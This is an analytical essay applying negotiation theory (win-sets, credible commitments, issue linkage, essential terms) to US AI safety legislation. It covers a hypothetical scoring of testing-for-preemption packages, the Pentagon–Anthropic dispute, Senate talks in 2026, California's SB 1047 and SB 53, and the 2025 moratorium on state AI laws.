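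Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes how the need for approval at home limits what negotiators can agree to in international talks. The agreements that could win approval make up a side's win-set, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. A small win-set helps in bargaining, because a negotiator can truthfully tell the other side that the legislature would reject anything more, but if it is too small, no deal is possible. Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator agrees in good faith and then cannot get the agreement ratified.

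Senators bargaining over an AI bill face the same problem inside one country. Any deal a few of them reach needs approval from a committee, both chambers and the president. Claims about these hurdles are easier to check than claims about a company's private costs, because votes and public statements are on record. But they can still mislead, since a party leader who says colleagues would never accept a term may not have tried to persuade them.

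Most bluffs have no commitment behind them, and conduct often reveals this. A bluffing party may keep negotiating after its own final deadline, make threats that contradict one another, or accept from one company what it called impossible from another. A party probably means what it says if it gives way on most issues, holds firm on one or two, and starts preparing to leave. But a patient bluffer can imitate most signs of sincerity, and an honest negotiator may extend a deadline because the talks are going well.

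Negotiators often exaggerate their limits because doing so can get them a better deal. Suppose the developer in the worked example, whose true limit is −3, announces that it will accept nothing below zero. If officials believe it, they can still offer mandatory testing, incident reporting and permanent preemption, worth +6 to them and +2 to the developer. The developer then gets 4 points more than it would from the three-year version. Suppose it insists on +3 instead. No package gives the developer that much and also gives the government more than the +4 it expects without a deal. The talks therefore fail, although both sides would have preferred several of the packages on the table to no deal.

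The developer also risks much less than the government. If talks heading for the three-year package collapse, the developer drops from −2 to −3 and the government from +8 to +4. A company that could gain 4 points by bluffing and lose 1 comes out ahead on average if the chance of collapse is below 80%. Officials should therefore expect exaggeration from a company that gains little from an agreement. They can make bluffing riskier by raising the chance of the later law, which worsens the developer's position if talks break down.

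### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic reversed the usual roles, because the company wanted to keep two safety terms and the government wanted to remove them. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

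On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts, and would cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the department. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

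Before these threats, Anthropic's no-deal alternative was to lose the department's business, including an agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier, which suggests that the company could accept that outcome. Hegseth's threats were an attempt to make it unacceptable. Two days later, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) said the threats did not change the company's position. Publishing the refusal made it harder to reverse, much like the bet in Schelling's example. Anthropic also cited its record, including several hundred million dollars of revenue it had given up by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure is the company's own, but it is the right kind of evidence, because companies that are bluffing seldom accept losses beforehand.

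The department's claimed limit looked weaker, because officials seem to have wanted a deal more than they admitted. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, in effect claiming a good alternative to a deal. But one threat rested on Claude being a danger to national security and the other on its being essential. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that immediately after the government announced its measures, the department was still pursuing a contract and saying "we are very close here". By August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

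The threat was real, though. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, yet the company would go on serving the department for up to six months. An official who privately wanted an agreement still carried out the punishment, so a negotiator cannot take an inconsistency like this as proof that the other side will not act.

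There may have been a zone of agreement. The two sides exchanged draft contract language from December until 4 March, and the limits had little practical effect in the short run because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. The argument was largely about who sets the rules, and by late February both sides had committed themselves in public. Hegseth had one rule for all AI contracts, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. Amodei had said that the company could not agree "in good conscience". These facts fit Schelling's warning about incompatible commitments well, although the published emails cannot prove that quieter talks would have succeeded.

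The courts have since split. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority found that the Pentagon acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow the disputed uses.

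Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

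While the September ruling stands, refusing a government customer can cost a developer much more than the contract. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In March, however, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the damage came mostly from customers' caution or from the wider measures that Lin later blocked. The next developer to receive a similar demand will have to count such a loss, multiplied by the chance that courts allow it, as part of its no-deal alternative.

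### The June executive order

The executive order of June 2026 shows how weak a government's position is when it needs the other side's consent and cannot threaten a worse alternative. An earlier version would have given officials 90 days to review a model before release. The version Trump signed made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days.

The White House accepted a cut from 90 days to 30, so 90 days cannot have been its limit. OpenAI announced that it would comply, so 30 days was within its limit, but nobody outside the companies learned whether they would have agreed to 45 or 60. Officials who want a longer period next time should not treat 30 days as the most the companies would accept.

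The worked example helps explain why developers accepted even that much. Voluntary testing lowers a developer's payoff by 1 point and brings no direct benefit, so a developer that expected no later law would decline. It should agree once it puts the chance of the later law above one in six, provided that cooperating makes the law less likely. Some companies may also have wanted the government's help in finding dangerous flaws, which would make testing less of a loss for them than the table assumes. Officials gave up nothing by accepting so little, because the order left Congress free to pass something stronger. The risk for safety advocates was that the order would reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

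The testing framework that officials completed in August changed what testing legislators could expect if they passed no bill, but its text was still hidden, so they could not easily judge by how much. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told Roll Call that the administration was doing some testing informally and that a law should firm it up. Trahan, who co-wrote the House draft with Obernolte, wanted the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety in public view "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Both were trying to turn an arrangement that a president can end at will into one that Congress controls.

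Once voluntary testing exists, a bill that offers only that adds very little. The table scores it at +2 for the government, but a legislator negotiating in the autumn of 2026 should have counted only what a statute would add, such as permanence and publication. A developer that presents its existing cooperation as a new concession is seeking something more in return for what it already provides.

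### The Senate talks and the midterms

The Senate negotiators in September 2026 had more to trade. They were Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and the majority leader, John Thune. They proposed giving the government power to block releases in exchange for preemption. According to Stan, a company would be able to challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have, and the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing and verification.

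On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described difficulties ahead, with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raising concerns. Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, but had said that she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

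Putnam's account suggests why three willing negotiators were not enough. Their draft had to satisfy Democrats such as Cantwell, who wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. It also needed the signature of Trump, who had called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. Most changes that made the text more acceptable to one side made it less acceptable to the other. Trump's refusal may not have been final, since he had signed the June order after holding up a broader one. But senators had little reason to take an unpopular vote on a bill that the president might veto. Thune himself doubted that the bill would get any traction, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

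Opponents also blocked a narrower bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent for a "kill switch" that companies would control. Unanimous consent passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects, so an objection shows one senator's limit but very little about what a majority would accept. Kennedy told Everett and Gold, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), that a broader AI law was impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session as well.

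The November elections changed both sides' alternatives. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027. They can now wait for committees they will run, so Klobuchar and Cantwell should ask for more in the lame-duck session than they would have accepted in September. Cruz will lose his chairmanship. A Republican who wants preemption has good reason to offer a stronger federal standard before January, because the next Congress is likely to offer less preemption in return.

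Developers also have reason to lower their reservation points. Investors seem to have reached a similar view. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the vote to the new outlook for AI. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is only rough evidence. Smith expects state laws to keep varying but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight may follow.

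However, Trump remains president after the elections, until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In the earlier case, each chamber was 80% likely to pass a bill and the president 30% likely to sign it, which gave a 19% chance of a law. If the elections raise each chamber to 95% and the president stays at 30%, the chance rises only to 27%. The developer's reservation point falls from −1.2 to −1.6, and it would still refuse the three-year package, which would leave it at −2. Raising the president's likelihood of signing from 30% to 40% would do more, increasing the chance of a law to 36% and bringing the package into the zone of agreement.

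A Democratic Congress therefore has less leverage over developers than one would expect from its majorities, unless it can write a bill that Trump would sign or that enough Republicans would help pass over a veto. The three December bills suit legislators who share Cantwell's objection, but they leave out preemption, the term most likely to win the president's signature. If the bills are opening positions, the sponsors can add some preemption later, but if they are final limits, developers may decide that they would lose little by waiting.

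## Deciding which issues to link

Whether to add preemption to the December bills is a choice about which issues to link. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied such choices across a range of international cases. Analysts often took the issues and parties as given, although negotiators can change both, sometimes with decisive effect. Adding an issue can create, widen, shrink or destroy a zone of agreement. Sometimes the deal survives but the stronger side takes more of the gain. Removing an issue can have any of the same effects.

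### What one more term can do

The worked example can show each of these effects in isolation if both reservation points are set back to zero, as if no later law were likely. None of the six terms can then pass alone, because each would leave one party worse off. The developer refuses testing and incident reporting, and the government refuses preemption and the liability shield. Some combinations of terms can still pass.

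| Package | Government | Developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | +6 | −4 | Developer refuses |
| Permanent preemption | −3 | +7 | Government refuses |
| Mandatory testing, permanent preemption | +3 | +3 | Deal |
| Mandatory testing, permanent preemption, incident reporting | +6 | +2 | Deal |
| Mandatory testing, permanent preemption, liability shield | −2 | +6 | Government refuses |
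| Mandatory testing, permanent preemption, incident reporting, liability shield | +1 | +5 | Deal |
| Voluntary testing, permanent preemption, incident reporting | +2 | +5 | Deal |

Mandatory testing and permanent preemption both fail on their own, but linking them leaves each side 3 points better off. Adding incident reporting gives the government 3 more points but leaves the developer with 1 fewer.

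The liability shield lowers the government's total by five points, and whether officials still sign depends on what else is in the package. Added to testing and permanent preemption alone, it takes the government from +3 to −2, and officials walk away. Added to the package that also contains incident reporting, it takes the government from +6 to +1, and officials would still sign because +1 is better than no deal. A developer strong enough to insist on the shield could then gain from it without risking the deal.

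The six terms allow 35 packages, since a package can hold at most one testing term and one preemption term. Both sides gain from only eight of them. Five of those eight are poor choices, because another package gives one side more and the other at least as much. The other three are the first two deals in the table and the last one. All three contain permanent preemption, because extending the override from three years to forever raises the developer's score by 4 points and lowers the government's by only 2.

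That result depends heavily on the government's averaged score of −3 for permanent preemption. Voluntary testing is a weak federal rule, so shutting out the states in that package is probably worse for the government than −3. If the score were −6, the government's total would be −1 and it should refuse.

Sebenius also warned that extra issues bring complexity, unforeseen interactions and a need for more information. One more yes-or-no issue would raise the number of packages from 35 to 71, and the negotiators would have to work out how it affects every term already under negotiation.

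### Paying with concessions instead of money

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most of the famous linkages of the time looked like attempts to use power over one issue to gain an advantage on another. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they offered an additional reason for linking issues, based on mutual interest. Linkage can replace a side payment, which is money one party gives another for accepting a deal.

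Suppose a point is worth the same amount of money to both sides. Mandatory testing is worth 6 points to the government and costs the developer 4, so the government could pay the developer the equivalent of 5 points and each would gain 1. Governments rarely do this. Legislators would have to vote to give public money to rich companies in return for safety tests on their products, and every company would have a reason to exaggerate what the tests cost. Permanent preemption is worth 7 points to the developer and needs no appropriation.

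For each point the developer gains, the government loses a third of a point with three-year preemption, a little under half with permanent preemption, and one and two-thirds with the shield. A negotiator who has to offer a concession should therefore start with preemption. With its reservation point back at zero, the developer refuses the three-year package of testing, reporting and preemption. Adding the shield makes the deal acceptable, at +3 for the government and +1 for the developer, but making the preemption permanent instead is better for both, at +6 and +2. The shield makes sense as a concession only if something else rules out permanent preemption.

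One clear advantage of money is that a payer can choose any amount. The table lists two lengths of preemption. In exchange for testing with reporting, a three-year override gives the developer too little and a permanent one gives it more than it needs. The developer would break even with an override worth 5 points, halfway between the two. Negotiators can look for one by varying the override's length or the subjects it covers.

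The ranking of packages also depends on the assumption that a point is worth the same to both sides. Under that assumption, mandatory testing, incident reporting and permanent preemption have the largest joint gain of any package, 8 points. If a government point were worth only half as much as a developer's, the version with voluntary testing would have the larger gain, 6 points to 5. Officials should therefore not treat the largest total as the best deal until they have some idea of how the two sides' points compare in value.

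### Issues that belong together

In *Why Collaborate* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished issues that negotiators link only for leverage from issues they link by substance, because they have come to see them as parts of one problem. Knowledge is central to his account because governments redraw the boundaries of an issue as they learn more about how things affect one another.

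People can disagree about which kind of link a package has. Haas thought the package in the Law of the Sea talks was "premature" and that its subjects had little in common except the ocean. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (Still More Complicated, 2011) quotes this judgement and calls it wrong. Shipping, fishing and seabed mining compete for the same water, so both views have some merit.

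Testing and preemption have a substantive link, since a stronger federal test leaves less for separate state tests to add. Certification and liability protection have a weaker link, which early versions of California's SB 813 relied on. Faster power plant permits have no such link to testing, since a developer needs the electricity whether or not anyone tests its models. A negotiator could still trade permits for testing, because the gains from a trade don't depend on whether the subjects are related.

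Whether the linked issues are related affects how long the trade lasts. If Congress later weakened federal testing, the argument for overriding the states would also weaken, and opponents could point that out. But if Congress weakened testing after the power plants were built, the developer would keep the plants. Leverage can also run into legal limits, and courts have split over those limits in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. One advantage of unrelated issues is that a negotiator can simply add up their scores.

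### A test for adding an issue

Before adding an issue, a negotiator should check that the two sides have different priorities, that the whole package produces more total gains than losses, and that no new party gains the power to block it. These checks test only whether the parties would accept a package, and a package that passes them can still weaken safety.

A negotiator can check the priorities by pairing a term the government wants with one the developer wants, then comparing the product of the two sides' gains with the product of their losses. If the product of the gains is larger and the parties can scale the terms up or down, some mix of the two terms leaves both sides better off. For mandatory testing and permanent preemption, the gains give 6 × 7 = 42 and the losses 4 × 3 = 12. The units cancel, so the calculation works even if nobody knows how a government point compares with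 a developer's.

Linking mandatory testing to the liability shield cannot benefit both sides, whatever the size of the shield, because the product of the gains (18) is smaller than the product of the losses (20). If *x* is the size of the shield, with 1 for the version in the table, the government gets 6 − 5*x* and gains only if *x* is below 1.2. The developer gets 3*x* − 4 and gains only if *x* is above 1.33. Incident reporting can be linked to the shield, because the product of the gains is 9 and the product of the losses is 5. Half a shield, perhaps a presumption of reasonable care instead of full immunity, would leave each side half a point ahead.

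The joint sum shows whether a package can benefit both sides. If the two sides' points are comparable and both reservation points are zero, a package with a negative sum must leave at least one side worse off. When the reservation points are not zero, the joint sum has to exceed their total. A positive sum does not guarantee agreement. Testing, permanent preemption and the shield add up to +4, but the government still refuses because it scores −2. Officials should then look for a term that shifts some of the gain to the losing side, as incident reporting does here by changing the scores from −2 and +6 to +1 and +5.

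The new parties that a linked issue brings in are harder to anticipate. Adding a tax credit for security spending to a testing bill would involve the Senate Finance Committee. Adding Amodei's proposal for stronger chip export controls would involve the Banking Committee and give chipmakers a reason to lobby against a bill they might otherwise have ignored.

Suppose the package with the largest joint sum needs the votes of a group of senators who gain 4 points from testing and reporting but lose 5 from permanent preemption. They would vote against it, even though both negotiating parties want it. Three-year preemption might satisfy the senators, but the developer would refuse. Mayer observes in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations* that the toughest bargaining is often inside a country, because an agreement in the national interest still creates winners and losers among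 its factions. He examines side payments within a country as a remedy. If the senators valued grants for state AI offices at 2 points, adding the grants would raise their total from −1 to +1 without changing the rest of the deal.

Adding parties can also make a deal possible. Sebenius described an owner selling a business of uncertain value to a more risk-averse buyer. Suppose the business is worth $100 million on average, the owner wants at least $90 million, and the buyer will pay at most $80 million. If the buyer brings in three equally cautious partners and they split the business four ways, the total discount for risk falls from $20 million to $5 million, so together they would pay up to $95 million. Insurers could play a similar part in an AI bargain. If they spread the risk of lawsuits at a reasonable price, developers would have less need of a liability shield, and negotiators could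 leave it out of the deal.

### Evidence from alliances and farm trade

Linkage is hard to study because failed talks leave few records. *Does Issue Linkage Work* (Poast 2012) added data on failed talks to an existing database of alliance treaties, then compared European negotiations between 1860 and 1945 in which a state offered trade concessions with similar ones in which nobody did. *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, the dissertation it grew from, estimates that an economic offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. The dissertation also found that vulnerable states lying between two recent enemies suffered fewer invasions when their alliances included trade terms.

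The 36-point estimate rests on few cases. Of the 308 negotiations in the full dataset, which starts in 1815, 181 ended in agreement and only 12 involved a trade offer. Historians may also have missed offers made in failed talks, and allowing for this cuts the largest possible effect to 23 points. For 1815–1859, the same method gives a 51-point reduction in the chance of agreement when trade offers were made, though the sample is very small. Free-trade treaties became an accepted tool of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860, so earlier governments may not have wanted what the other side was offering. States may also add trade terms mainly when they expect to agree anyway, and matching can only partly correct for this.

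Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, studied a harder case, US attempts to open farm markets in Japan and Europe. The data cover 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the European Union between 1970 and 1999. Davis scored each negotiation by how firmly it tied farming to other sectors. The scale ran from talks about farm goods alone to the Uruguay Round of 1986–1994, in which governments had to accept or reject a single package covering farming, industry and services. With other factors held constant, moving from no link to the strongest link raised the chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in Europe.

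Threats had less effect than linkage. Moving from no threat to the most severe kind added 38 points in Japan and had no clear effect in Europe. A ruling that Japan had broken trade law added 66 points, so linkage was not the only thing that worked there, but rulings did not work in Europe.

According to Davis, a package gives exporters a reason to lobby against farmers. When the head of the trade talks put every subject into one draft in December 1991, Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Japan later opened its rice market a little, which it had long refused to do. In a 1998 Asia-Pacific negotiation that let countries choose which parts to accept, business stayed largely silent and Japan refused even a small concession on fish. Davis's later article, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), supports this account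 with case studies.

The 70-point estimate probably overstates the effect of linkage. Davis counted each farm product as a separate negotiation, so the Uruguay Round alone supplies about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. The strongest category therefore draws heavily on one event, and the estimate includes the effects of anything else unusual about that round.

Neither researcher studied companies. Davis's mechanism applies best to Congress, where preemption would give large developers a reason to lobby for a testing law they might otherwise fight. It applies less well to a company's own decision, because a company has no equivalent of the farm lobby to outvote and mostly considers whether the package benefits it. Unlike a state negotiating a treaty, Congress can also act without the companies' consent. These studies make it more plausible that adding preemption would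 help a testing bill, but the 36- and 70-point figures can't be used to estimate how much.

### Taking issues out in California

California got its frontier AI law by removing provisions from an earlier bill, SB 1047, which failed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California’s SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024) lists duties that developers would have had to meet before training began, including a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The state attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have put duties on companies that supply computing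 power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, had already tried removing issues. Amendments in August 2024 dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, according to Wikipedia's entry on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition still grew. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024), but it passed the softened one 30–9. The Assembly vote was 48–16, six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

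Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties on computing suppliers, the new board, mandatory outside audits, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It kept whistleblower protections and a duty to report serious incidents, and it requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

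Wiener also added a term that limits the heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares smaller developers. Another requires those large companies to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A third preempts new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

Dropping issues from the bill also reduced opposition to it. Cloud companies no longer had duties to object to, and small developers had much less to fear. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

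The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) from the Office of the Governor of California was a poor guide to this outcome. Newsom complained in it that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 also singles out the largest models, and most of its duties fall on fewer companies. Newsom's real objection therefore seems to have been the burden on developers, although the case for state action had also changed over the year as Congress failed to pass a federal standard. If Wiener had taken the message at face value and extended the replacement bill to smaller models, it would probably have met even more resistance.

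How much safety California lost is debatable. *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, describes most of its safeguards as a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 keeps that duty but drops the backstop that gave companies a reason to write a good policy, so a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it now largely complies. The penalties also shrank. For a first violation that caused serious harm, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training the model, a maximum of at least $10 million for any model the bill covered. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

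The smaller law also gives federal negotiators something to offer developers that they lacked in 2024, because Congress now has a California statute to override. But because the law is light, developers would gain less from escaping it than they would have from escaping SB 1047, and officials who offer to preempt it should expect less in return.

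## Keeping essential safety terms out of the trade

Wiener got SB 53 passed by giving up provisions, and it is debatable whether the bill kept the provisions that mattered. A scoring table cannot settle that question, because enough small gains can offset any loss in the total. A package can leave both sides better off than no deal and still fail to achieve the government's purpose in negotiating.

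### A good score for a hollow package

With both reservation points at zero, the best package in the worked example was mandatory testing, incident reporting and permanent preemption, at +6 for the government and +2 for the developer. The developer could raise its total to +5 either by adding a liability shield, which would reduce the government's total to +1, or by replacing mandatory testing with voluntary testing, which would reduce it to +2. Both packages are still better than no deal for both sides, so officials who check only that their total is above zero would sign either one.

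Under the package with the liability shield, officials could still hold back a dangerous model, but the developer would face less liability if a model it released did harm. Voluntary testing would leave liability law unchanged, but the developer could decline the test, or fail it and release the model anyway. Three of the five points the government gains from the voluntary testing package come from incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong.

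A better no-deal alternative helps only partly. If a later law has a 50% chance of passing, the government's reservation point is +4, so it would refuse both packages. It would still accept voluntary testing and incident reporting with no preemption. That deal scores +5 for the government and −2 for the developer, which would also agree to it, but it would give officials no power to delay a release.

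Giving mandatory testing a much higher score would be a mistake. Suppose officials raise it from 6 to 20 to show how much it matters. A package of testing, permanent preemption and a liability shield, which they would have refused at its old score of −2, now scores +12. Negotiators who rely on the inflated score could secure testing but give up too much on other issues to get it.

### Fixing the minimum first

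The usual remedy is for officials to list their essential terms before any scoring. These are the terms without which they would refuse the whole package. They then score only the packages that contain all of them, and can trade freely above that minimum.

To decide whether a term is essential, officials can ask whether the package would still reduce the danger that led to the talks if the term were removed. Wanting a term very much does not make it essential. Mandatory testing qualifies if the danger is the release of a model that can do catastrophic harm, because no other term in the table lets anyone stop such a release. Whether incident reporting qualifies is less clear.

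The list should describe each term by what it does. "Mandatory testing" can stay in a deal in name but lose most of its force, so officials should write down who runs the test, whether it comes before internal use or only before release, who can delay the model, and what happens if the developer refuses. The list should also limit what officials may give away. The package with the liability shield includes both mandatory testing and incident reporting, so a list of only those two terms would allow it, while a requirement that existing liability law stay in force would rule it out.

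Eight packages leave both sides better off when the reservation points are zero, and that number falls quickly as the list grows.

| Essential terms | Acceptable packages left |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Mandatory testing | 4 |
| Mandatory testing, incident reporting | 3 |
| Mandatory testing, incident reporting, no liability shield | 1 |
| Mandatory testing, incident reporting, no liability shield, no permanent preemption | 0 |

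Officials who insist on all four conditions get no deal, but they could get one by giving up either of the last two. If the later law has a 50% chance of passing, however, the developer will accept a loss of up to 3 points. It would then agree to testing and reporting with three-year preemption. This package meets all four conditions and leaves the developer 2 points worse off. The number of conditions officials can insist on therefore depends on what the developer expects to happen if talks fail.

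Announcing the list of essential terms makes them harder for officials to abandon, as Schelling argued of public commitments, but a developer that knows officials must have testing can also demand more in return for it. A padded list is worse than a short one, because once officials give up one "essential" term, developers will doubt that the others are essential.

### How a draft loses its force

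Negotiators rarely delete an essential term. They are more likely to weaken it in a way that is hard to see from a summary but visible in the text of the draft.

Essential safety terms are most often traded away through weaker wording. A bill can keep its title and headings while a qualifier such as "reasonable", "undue" or "generally applicable" narrows what they cover. The Institute for Law & AI discusses this problem in proposals that would override state AI laws but spare "generally applicable" ones. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, bars anyone from copying a musician's voice without permission by any technological means. The state plainly passed it in 2024 because of AI, but the act never singles out AI, so nobody knows whether a court would consider it generally applicable. The best check is whether the new wording still covers a real law or model that the term is meant to cover.

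A duty can also keep its wording but lose its enforcement, leaving an obligation with no agency, deadline, penalty or budget behind it. A penalty can also be too small to matter. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that bear its heaviest duties. If a company can go to court to enforce its concession, while only an understaffed agency can enforce the safety term, the bargain favors the company more than the draft's wording suggests.

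Unrelated additions are harder to judge, since parties can trade across subjects that have nothing in common. The worrying ones benefit the people who would otherwise have defended the safety term. A senator who has insisted on mandatory testing may stop insisting once the bill also funds a research centre in their state. For this reason, a section that amends a law on another subject is worth a closer look.

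Finally, a concession can outlast the commitment it was traded for. The warning sign is a mismatch in start or end dates. Preemption may begin on the day the president signs the bill, while testing waits for an agency to write rules, or testing may expire while preemption continues. Suppose mandatory testing in the worked example's best package lapses after three years. The remaining terms, incident reporting and permanent preemption, are worth 0 to the government and +6 to the developer. If reporting also lapses, the package is worth −3 to the government, which would never have agreed to preemption alone.

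### The 2025 ban on state AI laws

A ban on state AI laws reached the Senate in 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax cuts and spending, which the House had passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. The ban would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems for ten years, with an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It was much wider than the three-year override in the 2026 House draft, which eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) describes as covering only state rules on model development. It also included no federal safety rules. The ban therefore failed the essential-terms test from the start, because it offered legislators worried about frontier risk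 nothing in exchange for the loss of state laws.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but restricts provisions that are not mainly about the budget. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains how Cruz rewrote the ban to fit these restrictions, calling it a "temporary pause" and making compliance a condition of receiving extra money from BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband networks. This linked the ban to spending, although broadband had little to do with AI.

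Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. The text added $500 million to a programme that had already allotted $42.45 billion to the states. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would lose access only to the new fund, and Cruz took the same position. Cantwell argued in a memo to colleagues, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that the condition applied to the whole sum, about 85 times as much. She used the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and had already passed laws requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing those laws even if it wanted none of the new money.

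Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, took a position between these readings in *The AI Moratorium*. They concluded that a state that took any of the new money and later broke the condition, even by accident, could lose its entire broadband grant. A state that refused the new money would face this risk only if the Commerce Department withdrew its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and then awarded the money again on the new terms. The condition benefited developers, and the lawyers thought companies could probably enforce it themselves. Companies could sue to block state laws without waiting for the department to act, because courts had read similar language in airline law that way.

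The Republicans who objected included 17 governors and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. According to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), Blackburn's main motives were Tennessee's own AI laws and her long campaign for children's safety online. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

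The compromise also specified that the named laws would survive only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In a second commentary, also titled *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), the two lawyers applied this wording to the ELVIS Act. AI companies bear almost all of the Act's burden, so the amendment probably would not have protected it, even though it was one of the laws the amendment was meant to protect. A coalition of more than 130 groups, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, objected that states would have to prove that their laws imposed no such burden.

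Supporters read the clause differently. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* called the loophole exaggerated and predicted that states would stretch the exemption to pass AI rules under other names. That could have happened, but the institute also wrote that the exemptions only clarified what the ban already allowed. On that reading, Blackburn had gained little beyond the shorter term. If both readings were plausible, judges would have had to decide law by law, in suits that companies could choose when to bring. Someone who considers it essential to protect particular state laws needs a text that protects them without a lawsuit.

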